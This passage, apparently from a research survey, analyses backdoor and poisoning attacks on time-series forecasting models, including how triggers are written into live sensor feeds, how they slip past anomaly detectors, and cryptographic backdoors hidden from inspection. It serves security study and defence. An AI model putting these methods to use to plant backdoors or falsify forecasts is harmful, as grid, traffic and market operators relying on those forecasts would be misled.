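With a random trigger, the attacker still controls the training and picks good channels and delays, and this version gets a little over halfway from the clean-trained model's error to that of the full attack. The version with an optimised trigger but a standard loss gets slightly less than halfway. Training control and trigger design therefore seem to matter about equally in this test, but their contributions can't be separated precisely. The drops in attack performance from removing each of the five parts, using the trigger copied from real data, add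 up to twice BadTime's whole improvement over the clean-trained model, so the parts evidently depend on one another.

None of these versions shows what BadTime could do without training control. Even with the standard loss, the attacker trains the trigger together with the victim's model and edits windows individually. Testing that would require writing the finished trigger into a stored series and having someone else train on it in the usual way.

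Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of an attack on classifiers, called TSBA. In both, a generator network adds a trigger to each series, limited to 10% of the signal's range, and the attacker alternates between training the generator and training a classifier. In the version with training control, the victim receives that classifier. In the data-only version, the attacker uses the finished generator to poison 10% of the training set, and the victim trains a new classifier on that set.

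They tested three model designs on each of 13 datasets:

| Average result | Training control | Data only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggered inputs assigned to the attacker's class | 99% | 82% |
| Clean accuracy lost, single-channel data (points) | 2.45 | 5.09 |
| Clean accuracy lost, multi-channel data (points) | 2.25 | 4.63 |

Training control raised the success rate by 17 percentage points and halved the loss of accuracy. Trigger design made less difference. A fixed imitation of electrical hum, which needs no optimisation, succeeded 74% of the time on average, eight points less than the data-only version of TSBA.

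Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data-only version reduces accuracy more partly because the victim's training set lacks the clean originals of the poisoned examples. An attacker who runs the training can include both the originals and the poisoned examples, much as BadTime's attacker can leave neighbouring windows clean.

TSBA suggests that a strong attack can remain dangerous when the attacker no longer controls training. But TSBA's attacker only has to push an input into one of a few classes, whereas BadTime's attacker has to make the model output a 52-step curve. Losing control of training could therefore weaken an attack on a forecasting model much more, especially when the attacker targets one channel among hundreds.

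### GridTroj, and what forecast error leaves out

The kind of control an attack needs is not always obvious. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents GridTroj, an attack on the solar and wind power forecasts that electricity distribution networks use to plan their operations. The paper describes the setting as black-box, with an attacker who sees only the inputs and outputs of the forecasting model and the planning software.

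The attack requires control of the training process because it trains the trigger generator and the forecasting model together. The forecasting model first trains on clean data for 20 epochs. The attacker then alternates between training the generator and training the model, giving extra weight to poisoned examples that the model has not yet learned.

The black-box claim would make sense if the forecasting model were a surrogate. Chen and colleagues say that the attacker could upload the poisoned data, and their procedure produces a poisoned dataset as well as a backdoored model. But the tests they describe use the jointly trained model, so the results mainly apply to an attacker who controls training. Chen and colleagues imagine independent vendors managing individual data streams or forecasting models. Of these vendors, only one who supplied the forecasting model could carry out the attack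 as tested.

In GridTroj, Chen and colleagues also measured the damage that false forecasts cause. They gave each forecast to software that plans the network's operation and applied the resulting plan to what really happened. They then compared the outcome with that of the best possible plan. The table shows how much worse the outcome was, averaged over four test networks.

| Task | Clean-trained | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
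| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Both, with electric vehicle charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

GridTroj caused more damage than BackTime while distorting the forecast less, because its attacker chooses the false forecast for its effect on the planning task. The attacker finds the part of the day when an error would do the most harm, searches past data for realistic sequences that would cause problems then, and adjusts them to be more harmful.

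In one example, the backdoored model overestimated solar power. As a result, the network stored too little energy in its batteries, had to buy electricity at peak prices, and cut back electric vehicle charging. The false forecast did not change the settings of the network's transformer and capacitor banks.

When Chen and colleagues replaced this planning step with BackTime's simpler choice of target, the damage in the combined task fell from 27.8% to 17.7%, close to BackTime's result. Removing GridTroj's additions to the training reduced the damage only to 22.9%. The choice of false forecast therefore mattered more than the additions to the training. That choice depends on knowing the operator's planning problem, and an attacker who controls only the dataset might know it too.

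The results also suggest that a forecast can come much closer to the attacker's target without doing much more harm. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, BadTime's triggered error was less than half of BackTime's, but here the damage it added beyond a clean-trained model's was only 14% to 39% greater than BackTime's. The two sets of tests used different data and models, so this isn't a direct comparison.

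### Attacks that leave the stored data clean

Attackers with some control of training don't have to alter the victim's stored data, in which case even a perfect check of the dataset would find nothing.

An attacker can alter the training code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) considers an attacker who changes only the code that computes the loss, for example in a shared software library. When a victim trains a model with it, the altered code adds a backdoor term to the loss. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the victim's data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker therefore can't tune the balance between ordinary accuracy and the backdoor by hand, as Xiang and colleagues did, so the code must do this automatically.

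The demonstrations involve images and text. In one, the model rates every review that contains a certain name as positive. The attacker needs no access to the live inputs, because the name appears in reviews anyway. A backdoor in a forecasting model might use a pattern that sometimes occurs in real traffic, but the attacker would then not control when the false forecast appears.

Inspecting the code could reveal the change, but *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that loss code is hard to audit in practice. The review also suggests that code poisoning could reach more victims than any other kind of backdoor attack, because it corrupts low-level code that many projects share.

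An attacker can damage a model by changing only the order of its training examples. Neural networks adjust their parameters after each small batch, so the order affects the result. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports tests on classifiers in which some orderings lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and others by about 80. An attacker targeting a forecasting model would usually need control of the training software to do this, because it typically shuffles the training windows. The accuracy figures also measure general damage, which is much easier to notice than a backdoor.

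*TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can modify a stored time series classifier after training but has never seen its training data. The attacker alters examples from an unrelated dataset until the classifier assigns some of them to each of its classes, then uses them as a rough substitute for the missing data. The attacker adds a trigger to copies of these examples and continues training the classifier, using a loss that trains it to assign triggered examples to the attacker's chosen class and to classify the others as it did before.

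Across eight datasets and four model designs, a fixed trigger succeeded 86.3% of the time, but average clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. A random trigger succeeded 90.3% of the time and lowered accuracy to 67.0%. Dong and colleagues describe the attacker as changing only a few parameters, yet their procedure retrains the network for 1,000 epochs and freezes only its normalisation layers. An owner who retested the model would probably notice the drop. TSBA's attacker, who had the real training data, lost only about two points of accuracy, so access to the data still helps someone who controls the model.

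### Undetectable backdoors

The attacks above leave open whether a sufficiently careful victim could always find the backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a careful victim could not find the backdoor in some classifiers. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can hide a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

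Their most general method uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check a signature. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model produces whatever output the attacker wants. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, and it is practically impossible to make one without the secret key.

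Goldwasser and colleagues' method can add a backdoor to any classifier and needs no training data. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient test that queries the model can distinguish the backdoored model from the original, and even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. But a person who examines the network's weights might recognise the added check, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

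A signature would also be a fragile trigger for a forecasting system, because the attacker would have to set exact digits in the live readings, and rounding or gap-filling could change those digits.

A different method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to a simple network based on random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π( gᵢ · x + bᵢ ) ) )

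Here x is the input, and the sign of the sum decides between two classes. The training procedure draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks the same but contains a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer.

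Detecting this backdoor would require distinguishing the doctored numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this would mean solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard and use as a basis for encryption. They give a similar construction for a more common type of network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption. With the hidden backdoor, unlike the signature method, anyone who compares an input before and after triggering can work out the key and use it.

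In this construction, the attacker uses the agreed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could demand proof that the company followed the procedure exactly and still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

These theorems concern classifiers, and the fully hidden backdoors exist only for small networks whose first layer stays random. Most forecasting models adjust all their layers during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive such training. They doubt that an attacker could hide a backdoor as well by poisoning data, because statistical tests can detect the traces that poisoned examples leave in a model.

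## Writing the trigger into live inputs, and the dispute over controlling all variables

A backdoor has no effect until the attacker writes its trigger into the live readings, on the right channels and before the model makes its forecast.

### Working out the trigger in time

An attacker who targets a classifier can usually see the whole input before adding a trigger. With a live forecast, the attacker has to prepare each false reading before the true one arrives, so Lin and colleagues designed BackTime's trigger generator to use only earlier readings.

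Suppose an attacker wants to falsify the forecast that a model trained on PEMS03 makes at 18:00. The trigger fills the last four five-minute steps, from 17:40 to 18:00. To generate it, the attacker needs readings from the previous six steps, from 17:10 to 17:40, on every attacked channel. The generator produces all four values at once, and the attacker adds them to each channel's last genuine reading. In the standard setting, the attacker must collect half an hour of live readings from 107 detectors, run the generator almost immediately, and then control the same detectors for 20 minutes.

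The effort required also depends on where the attacker has access. PeMS receives readings every 30 seconds and combines them into five-minute figures. An attacker who can edit the five-minute figures has to change only four numbers per channel. Tampering with a loop detector in the road instead means falsifying 40 reports so that they combine to give those four numbers.

A single trigger may not work for long. By 18:05 the model's history contains the trigger followed by a genuine reading, whereas in the poisoned training data the trigger was followed by the target pattern. The published error figures cover each triggered forecast separately, so they don't show whether the false forecast would last through the next few updates. An attacker who wanted road signs to show false congestion for an hour might have to keep writing triggers.

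TDBA, the attack that delays the target pattern, has two trigger generators. According to *Beyond Immediate Activation*, one of them produces the trigger from the 12 steps that follow it, with the target pattern already written in. The pattern fills only seven of those steps, and the other five hold real future readings. An attacker editing a stored file has those readings, but an attacker on a live system would have to guess them.

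TDBA's other generator uses past readings and the intended delays, so it could run live. On weather data, it did nearly as well as the backward generator, with an average error of 3.68 at the attacked positions. But on ETTh1, only the backward generator beat BackTime, with an error of 2.22 against 2.74, while the generator that could run live had an error of 2.90.

*Beyond Immediate Activation* also suggests that an attacker could create a trigger physically, by controlling the traffic at intersections. The readings would then be accurate, so checking the sensors would not reveal the attack. But BackTime's triggers are shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, in a set order, on many detectors at once, and it seems very hard to control real traffic that precisely.

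BadTime's attacker has less to work out, because the finished trigger is one fixed set of values that they can write over the sensor readings without seeing them. But in the tests by Xiang and colleagues, each of the trigger's two 14-step segments starts between 14 and 50 steps before the forecast. On the hourly ETTh1 data, the attacker has to control each channel for 14 hours and may have to begin two days ahead. On the daily exchange-rate data, they would have to supply 14 days of false rates.

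An attacker could act at shorter notice by training the backdoor to respond to segments at the very end of the history. When Xiang and colleagues tried this on ETTh1, the error between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's target rose from 0.312 to 0.445. The attack was weaker, but its forecasts were still much closer to the target than those of the clean-trained model, which had an error of 0.781.

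### TimeGuard's objection

In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues gave two reasons for designing their defence, TimeGuard, around BackTime's threat model rather than BadTime's. The first was that BadTime requires full control of the training pipeline, which they consider less practical than control of a dataset. The second was that it assumes "unrealistic control over all input variables", which typically come from several real-world data sources. They ran some tests against BadTime but left a full evaluation under its threat model to future work.

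They are right that BadTime requires control of training, but their claim about controlling all input variables does not match the attack. In the 2025 version they cite, Xiang and colleagues already ranked the channels by influence on the target and put trigger segments only into the highest-ranked ones.

The 2025 version left room for misunderstanding because its list of the attacker's abilities covered the training data and the training schedule but not how the trigger would get into the live inputs. The revised version specifies that the attacker writes the trigger into "a few input variables" of the deployed model, and it fixes the number at two for every dataset, whether the dataset has seven channels or 321. This answers TimeGuard's objection, although the revision does not cite TimeGuard.

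Part of the disagreement may come from confusing read access with write access. BadTime's attacker must read every channel, because the network that ranks the channels compares each one with all the others. An attacker who runs the training can do this easily, since the client hands over the whole dataset, and can also change any channel during training. But this doesn't let the attacker write to the client's live feed, where the attack needs write access to only two channels.

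Controlling more channels would not even help. Xiang and colleagues kept the total length of the trigger at 28 steps on ETTh1 and varied the number of channels that carried it:

| Channels carrying the trigger | Triggered error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 0.448 |

They suggest that spreading the same trigger over more channels leaves a shorter fragment in each, which is harder for the model to learn. An attacker who controlled all seven channels would therefore do better to write the trigger into only a few of them, at least with a trigger of this length.

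A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. The attacker needs only two channels, but the choice of channels matters. Picking them at random weakened the attack more than any other change Xiang and colleagues tested, and made the results vary most between runs. If the two most influential channels belong to different organisations, the attacker has to get into both or accept a weaker backdoor.

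### How much each attack has to write

The table shows what an attacker has to change to trigger one false forecast, using each attack's standard settings.

| | BackTime | TDBA | BadTime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | PEMS03 | PEMS03 | ETTh1 |
| Channels written | 107 of 358 | 107 of 358 | 2 of 7 |
| Steps per channel | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Readings changed | 428 | 428 | 28 |
| Share of the model's input | 10% | 10% | 4% |
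| Time on each channel | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 14 hours |
| Position | The last 4 steps before the forecast | The last 4 steps before the forecast | Starts 14 to 50 steps before the forecast |
| Live readings needed first | The previous 6 steps on all 107 channels | The same, and for one generator the future as well | None |

If the number of live channels makes a threat model unrealistic, that objection applies more strongly to BackTime than to BadTime. Yet Nguyen and colleagues adopt BackTime's threat model, including its live trigger, in which they say the attacker overwrites the most recent input steps on every attacked channel.

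They also tested TimeGuard against an attacker who poisons all the channels, the kind of control they call unrealistic in BadTime. They present this as an extreme case, and the defence still scored 0.748 on a scale where 0.5 means it made no difference. It is sensible to test a defence against an attacker stronger than any real one is likely to be, so this doesn't count against TimeGuard. But it makes the number of live channels a poor reason to prefer BackTime's threat model to BadTime's.

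The size of the gap depends on the dataset. On the seven-channel ETT data, 30% of the channels is two or three, about the same as BadTime's two. On the electricity data, 30% would be 96 of 321 customers, while BadTime's attacker would alter two and change less than 0.1% of the readings the model receives.

The attack in BackTime also doesn't require 30% of the channels. Obioma and colleagues found a substantial effect on PEMS03 when they attacked 10%, though that would still be about 36 detectors.

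BadTime's attacker needs to control only a small number of channels, but for longer. Someone with brief access to a central database might find it easier to change 428 readings over 20 minutes than to control two channels for 14 hours. Someone who has to tamper with equipment in the field would find two meters far easier to manage than 107 detectors.

### Channels and sources are different counts

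Nguyen and colleagues base their objection on the number of data sources, but the papers report only the number of channels. One source can supply hundreds of channels, and one seems to have done so in most of the benchmark datasets.

| Dataset | Channels | What they measure | Where the data come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 each | Six power loads and an oil temperature | Transformers in a Chinese power grid |
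| Weather | 21 | Weather variables, every 10 minutes | A weather station in Jena, Germany |
| PEMS03 | 358 | Traffic flow, every 5 minutes | California's transportation department |
| Electricity | 321 | Customers' hourly electricity use | A public archive, the UCI repository |
| Exchange | 8 | Daily exchange rates against the US dollar | Not stated |

The papers disagree about the weather data. Lin and colleagues cite the Jena station's website but describe hourly records of 12 variables from nearly 1,600 places in the United States between 2010 and 2013. That doesn't fit the dataset they used, which by their own count has 21 variables and 52,696 time steps. Xiang and colleagues describe it as 21 variables recorded every 10 minutes throughout 2020, and at that interval 52,696 steps cover almost exactly the 366 days of that leap year. The difference matters for the threat model because a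 network of 1,600 places might involve many operators, while all 21 channels from a single station probably pass through the same equipment. An attacker who got into that equipment could write to any of them.

An attacker altering 107 channels of the PEMS data might need many break-ins or only one, depending on where the readings are changed. At the roadside, the attacker has to interfere with equipment at many locations. From there, the readings pass through a district's computer and then the statewide archive, where a single intrusion could reach all of them. The forecasting system's data source also matters, because changing the archive would not affect a model that takes its readings directly from the district.

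The exchange rates are a more extreme case. Nobody could realistically move two currencies in the actual market to match a trigger. But if a forecaster buys all eight rates from one data provider, an attacker inside that provider could change two of them as easily as one.

Xiang and colleagues name the repository for the electricity data but not the company that metered the 321 customers. If one utility collected the readings, an attacker could change two customers' figures by tampering with two meters or by getting into the utility's database once.

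Deployed systems may be less convenient for the attacker. A grid operator might combine its own load readings with temperatures from a weather service and output from privately owned solar farms. Chen and colleagues imagine such an arrangement in their work on GridTroj, with independent vendors managing separate data streams. If BadTime's ranking picked one load channel and one temperature channel, the attacker would need access to two organisations at about the same time.

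Nguyen and colleagues seem to have this situation in mind, and their objection is reasonable there. However, they cite no evidence for their claim that input variables typically come from several sources, and the benchmarks can't be used to test it, because researchers mostly assembled them from a single provider's records. Judging a particular system requires knowing how many separate organisations or computers supply the channels that carry the trigger, since 107 channels from one database can be easier to control than two from different companies.

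### Would anyone notice the trigger?

An operator may run anomaly detectors on incoming readings. Xiang and colleagues tested BadTime's trigger against two such detectors, USAD and GDN, on six of their seven datasets, leaving out the electricity data. USAD learns to compress and rebuild normal data and flags whatever it rebuilds badly. GDN learns how the channels relate to one another and flags readings that don't fit those relationships.

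They trained both detectors on clean data and allowed a false alarm on 5% of clean windows. As a control, to check that the detectors worked at all, they shifted the readings at the trigger's positions by three standard deviations. The table shows the percentage of altered windows that each detector flagged. The BadTime figures are averages over six forecasting models.

| Dataset | USAD, BadTime | USAD, control | GDN, BadTime | GDN, control |
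| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1 | 5.2 | 38.2 | 5.0 | 85.8 |
| ETTh2 | 4.5 | 46.1 | 4.8 | 99.9 |
| ETTm1 | 8.0 | 25.4 | 5.1 | 27.2 |
| ETTm2 | 4.9 | 44.7 | 4.3 | 100.0 |
| Weather | 6.0 | 20.5 | 4.9 | 66.6 |
| Exchange | 5.6 | 57.3 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

Both detectors flagged BadTime's trigger about as often as clean data. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to how the attacker builds the trigger, starting from a copy of real readings and keeping it smooth and within each channel's normal range.

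The control also shows that the detectors were not very good. USAD missed more than 40% of the crude shifts on every dataset, and on the exchange rates GDN flagged them less often than clean data. If a detector misses a shift of three standard deviations, its results reveal little about how detectable a subtle trigger is. The results for GDN on ETTh2 and ETTm2 are the most convincing, because there it caught nearly every crude shift and still missed BadTime.

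Even on ETTm2, GDN could partly distinguish windows containing the trigger from clean ones. Its AUC for BadTime was 0.632. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered window as more abnormal than a clean one, so 0.5 means guessing. An operator who accepted more false alarms might therefore catch some of the triggers. On ETTh1, spreading the trigger over three channels instead of two raised GDN's AUC from 0.502 to 0.609, which gives the attacker another reason to use few channels.

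The evidence on BackTime's live trigger is weaker, because researchers have mostly run the detectors on its poisoned data. Lin and colleagues searched the poisoned training set and found AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65. *Beyond Immediate Activation* reports a similar test of TDBA on traffic data, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53.

Xiang and colleagues compared the two attacks by giving the detectors the data each victim would see. This was the live input for BadTime and a series containing both the trigger and the target pattern for BackTime. Both detectors did better against BackTime than against BadTime on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.80. On the weather data, USAD's AUC was almost the same for both attacks (0.541 for BackTime and 0.539 for BadTime). In the 2025 version of the paper, they had claimed that BadTime was more than three times as stealthy, based on a different test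 that had no control.

None of these tests measures how easily an operator would notice BackTime's trigger in live readings, where it appears without the target pattern. There is less to find in each channel, but 107 channels change at the same moment, which a detector that checks them all together might pick up. The operator would have little time to react, because the model uses the trigger as soon as its fourth step arrives. With BadTime, the first false readings arrive at least 14 steps before the forecast, so on hourly data the operator has more than half a day to find them.

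## What an attacker can do with one or a few data sources

An attacker who breaks into one organisation can change only the readings that organisation supplies. Some attackers don't have to break in, because they are one of the sources. A factory's electricity use is part of the demand that a grid operator forecasts, and a company supplies the sales figures that investors use to predict its profits. How much these attackers can do depends on how heavily the forecast relies on the data they control, and on whether they interfere during training or once the model is in use.

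### Moving a simple forecast on a limited budget

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, worked out the best attack on a basic kind of forecaster. The attack happens at forecast time, despite the word "poisoning" in the title. The model is already fixed, and the attacker changes only the recent values used as input.

An autoregressive model of order d, written AR(d), predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last d values:

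xₜ = θ₁xₜ₋₁ + θ₂xₜ₋₂ + … + θ_d xₜ₋d

To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds each forecast back in as if it were a real reading. The attacker chooses a set of changes δ to the last d values, so that the forecasts come as close as possible to a target:

minimise over δ: Σₖ wₖ · ( forecastₖ(x + δ) − targetₖ )²

subject to: size of δ ≤ β

The weights wₖ set how much the attacker cares about each day, and β is the budget. Alfeld and colleagues give several examples of budgets. Someone with a network of hijacked computers can add a limited number of false visits to a website each day but can't remove real ones. A gas trader with a limited store can inflate past figures by a fixed total. A paper mill can raise its electricity use by switching on heaters or lower it by cutting production, and either costs money. In all of these cases the forecasts change in proportion to δ, so standard software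 can find the exact optimum.

An AR(1) model is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose that regional electricity demand is now 10 megawatts above its average, and that the forecaster expects each day's excess to be 0.8 times the previous day's. The forecasts for the next three days are then 8, 6.4 and 5.12. A mill wants all three to be 12 and can raise today's reading by at most 3 megawatts. A change of δ raises the forecasts by 0.8δ, 0.64δ and 0.512δ, so the mill minimises

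(8 + 0.8δ − 12)² + (6.4 + 0.64δ − 12)² + (5.12 + 0.512δ − 12)²

| Change to today's reading | Forecasts | Squared distance from the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.0, 6.4, 5.1 | 94.7 |
| 3 megawatts (the budget) | 10.4, 8.3, 6.7 | 44.7 |
| 7.9 megawatts (the best with no limit) | 14.3, 11.4, 9.1 | 13.7 |

The mill more than halves the distance within its budget. But even an unlimited budget can't produce a flat forecast of 12, because every AR(1) forecast must be 0.8 times the one before. With a higher-order model, of order d, an attacker who controls all of the last d values can usually choose the first d forecasts, and the model then determines the rest. In Alfeld and colleagues' AR(2) example, the attacker could get forecasts of 1 and then 10, but the third would have to be 4.4.

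The attacker also has to know the model's weights, which are easy to work out if the forecasts are public. In the mill example, dividing 6.4 by 8 gives the weight of 0.8. Finding the weights of a higher-order model takes only a few more forecasts.

Alfeld and colleagues tried the attack on US natural gas prices from 2014, using an AR(5) model and a ten-day forecast. One attacker wanted price peaks on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips. Both could only raise past prices, by a small total amount. The first came very close to the best achievable forecast. The second produced the later dip but did less well on the earlier one. (Raising a past value can lower a later forecast if the model gives that value a negative weight.)

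These results assume a forecaster who doesn't expect an attack. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (2017), the same three researchers calculated the forecaster's best response and found that it cut the loss by 78% to 97% in ten futures markets.

### Changing what the model learns

Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, moved the attack to the training stage. In their example, a company's owner wants a buyer to forecast high profits. The owner reschedules sales or large purchases, which can be legal, so that past profits show a recovery. The buyer then fits a model to those figures. The owner knows the whole series and how the buyer will fit the model.

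The effect of changing one value depends on its position, because most values are both an answer the model is fitted to predict and an input for predicting the next value. Take the four readings 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.12. An ordinary least-squares fit to them gives θ = 0.8. Adding 3 to the third reading raises θ only to 0.806, because the higher value makes the step before it look like growth and the step after it look like a steeper fall. Adding 3 to the last reading raises θ to 0.894, because that reading is only an answer. The next forecast rises from 4.1 to 7.3, partly because θ is higher and partly because the forecast starts from a higher value.

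One value has this much influence only because the series is so short. In a model fitted to years of data, changing one training value would barely affect the result, but the latest reading has the same weight in a forecast however long the training record is. An attacker who can change only a few values will therefore often do better to wait until the model is in use and alter its live inputs.

### Acting before the next value arrives

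The attacker in the 2016 paper sees all the recent values before changing any of them, which is impossible on a live feed. Alfeld and colleagues note that an attacker working on a live feed can never do better than this one.

*Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) solves this sequential version, again at forecast time. The attacker changes the quantity being forecast rather than the report of it, and tries to keep the forecasts on a chosen path at the lowest total cost. If the attacker knows the forecasting model and the system is linear, a standard method from control engineering gives the best change at each step. For nonlinear systems, the attacker plans several steps ahead, makes the first change, and then plans again. An attacker who doesn't know the system's behavior must first estimate it from observations.

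How much an attacker has to add depends heavily on whether they change the report or the quantity itself. Suppose the amount of gas in a store is 10 units above normal and the excess shrinks to 0.8 of its size each day. On three consecutive days, an attacker wants the forecast for the following day to be 12 units above normal, so the reading must be 15 above normal each time (0.8 × 15 = 12). If they falsify the readings, the true excess keeps shrinking (10, 8, 6.4), and they have to add 5, then 7, then 8.6 units, or 20.6 in all. If they pump in real gas, they have no false readings to hide, and most of the gas is still there the next day, so they add 5, then 3, then 3 units, or 11 in all.

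This advantage depends on the change lasting. A mill's extra demand disappears when the mill turns the heaters off, so it would have to pay the full amount every day.

### Base stations that know only their own traffic

Mobile networks forecast traffic with data from many base stations, any of which could be malicious. In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li studied training-time attacks by stations that can read and change only their own data and don't cooperate. The experiments used records of text messages, calls and internet use from Milan and Trentino in Italy, with 100 randomly chosen stations in each area, 20 of them malicious by default.

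In the central version, every station uploads its data and the network operator trains one model. A malicious station can alter each of its own values by up to 20% of the range between its quietest and busiest moments. It uses surrogate models trained on its own data to design the changes. Since it can't see the clean data from other stations, it imitates the mix of clean and altered data by applying its changes to a random fifth of its own examples at each step.

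The table shows the mean squared error on untouched test data from all 100 stations, for a recurrent neural network.

| Data | Clean training | 20 malicious stations | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milan, texts | 0.317 | 0.580 | 83% |
| Milan, calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 149% |
| Milan, internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 240% |
| Trentino, texts | 2.008 | 3.596 | 79% |
| Trentino, calls | 0.672 | 1.140 | 70% |
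| Trentino, internet | 3.845 | 6.402 | 66% |

The attack worked about as well when the attacker guessed the wrong network design. But it caused general damage, which is easier to achieve than a specific false forecast, and it required a fifth of the stations to be malicious. Error rose with the number of malicious stations, so one in a hundred would presumably do much less damage.

In federated training, a malicious station controls a small part of the training process as well as its own data. The stations keep their data private, and the operator sends the current model to ten of them in each round. Each station trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the operator averages the updates. In Zheng and Li's attack, the malicious station trains the model to make worse forecasts and then multiplies its update by a thousand or more.

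With plain averaging, the error on Milan's text messages rose to 1.6 billion from 0.37. Zheng and Li point out that even a single malicious station might ruin the model this way. However, any operator would notice a model that bad and could easily reject updates of that size. When the operator screened out abnormally large updates and kept only those that resembled one another, the error rose by only 5% to 16% in Milan. In Trentino it rose by 8% for internet use and 11% for calls, but by 91% for text messages.

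In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can take over genuine base stations. Their attacker instead adds fake stations, which need no traffic data. Each fake station receives the shared model and sends back a version moved towards a model the attacker chose in advance, but about ten times as far as needed to reach it.

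In a test against an operator who takes the median of the updates instead of the average, the mean absolute error was 0.211 without an attack. It rose to 0.229 when fake stations made up 5% of the network and 0.258 at 10%, but at 20% the model failed, with an error above 100. The attacker therefore has to supply a substantial share of the stations. The operator also has to accept updates from stations it didn't install, which may be as hard to arrange as a break-in.

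Zhang and colleagues also reran Zheng and Li's federated attack on Milan's internet data. With plain averaging, the attack raised the mean absolute error to only 0.698, compared with 5,941 in Zheng and Li's own test. The result evidently depends heavily on the settings, so neither figure reliably predicts how much the attack would raise the error in a real network.

More recent tests by Obioma and colleagues show that BackTime can plant a backdoor using far fewer channels than usual. On the 21-channel weather data, when the attacker poisoned two channels, the forecast was closer to the target pattern than to the truth 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 4.3% without it. With only one poisoned channel, the rates were 38.1% and 6.2%. On the electricity data, with 16 of the 321 customers poisoned, the rates were 94.5% and 1.5%. As with any BackTime attack, the attacker must control those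 channels at both training and forecast time.

### Misleading one forecast through another series

Models that forecast many series together use each series to help predict the others. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could distort the forecast for one series without altering its history. Their example is an investor who trades other stocks to distort the forecast for a target stock.

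The attacker interferes at forecast time with DeepVAR, a neural network that predicts a range of possible values for ten series at once. They know the model fully and may alter the recent history of at most κ series other than the target, with a cap on the size of each change. In the simpler version, the attacker calculates the most damaging changes to all the series, then keeps only the changes to the κ series where they are largest. In a randomised version, the attacker learns a probability distribution over which series to change and by how much.

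The table shows the forecast loss for the target series. A higher loss means a worse forecast. The electricity tests had one target series and the traffic tests had two.

| Other series altered (κ) | Electricity, simple | Electricity, randomised | Traffic, simple | Traffic, randomised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
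| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.999 | 0.362 | 0.353 |

On the electricity data, altering one other customer's history raised the loss by 20% with the simple attack and 50% with the randomised one. On the traffic data, altering one to three other series made almost no difference. One source can therefore influence forecasts for another, but the effect depends on the relationship the model has learned between them.

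The attacker also has to know those relationships. Liu and colleagues designed one attack using a model of the altered electricity series alone, and when they fed the result to DeepVAR, its loss rose from 0.288 to 0.322. When they designed the changes using DeepVAR itself, the loss rose to 0.390, about three times the increase. An attacker who has broken into one company may have years of that company's data and still not know how a forecaster combines it with data from other companies.

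*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of large pretrained forecasting models, found that the readings closest to the forecast tend to be the most vulnerable, which helps an attacker who has only brief access. But an attacker altering live inputs can usually set each reading only once, and a model with a 12-step history uses that reading in 12 successive forecasts. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing attacks calculate their changes separately for each forecast's input. Attacking 12 successive forecasts could therefore require 12 different false values for the same reading.

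### A single satellite and the world's weather

Weather forecasts use an unusually wide range of sources, including ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and nearly a hundred satellites run by different countries. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) argues that an attacker who controlled one satellite could still change the forecast.

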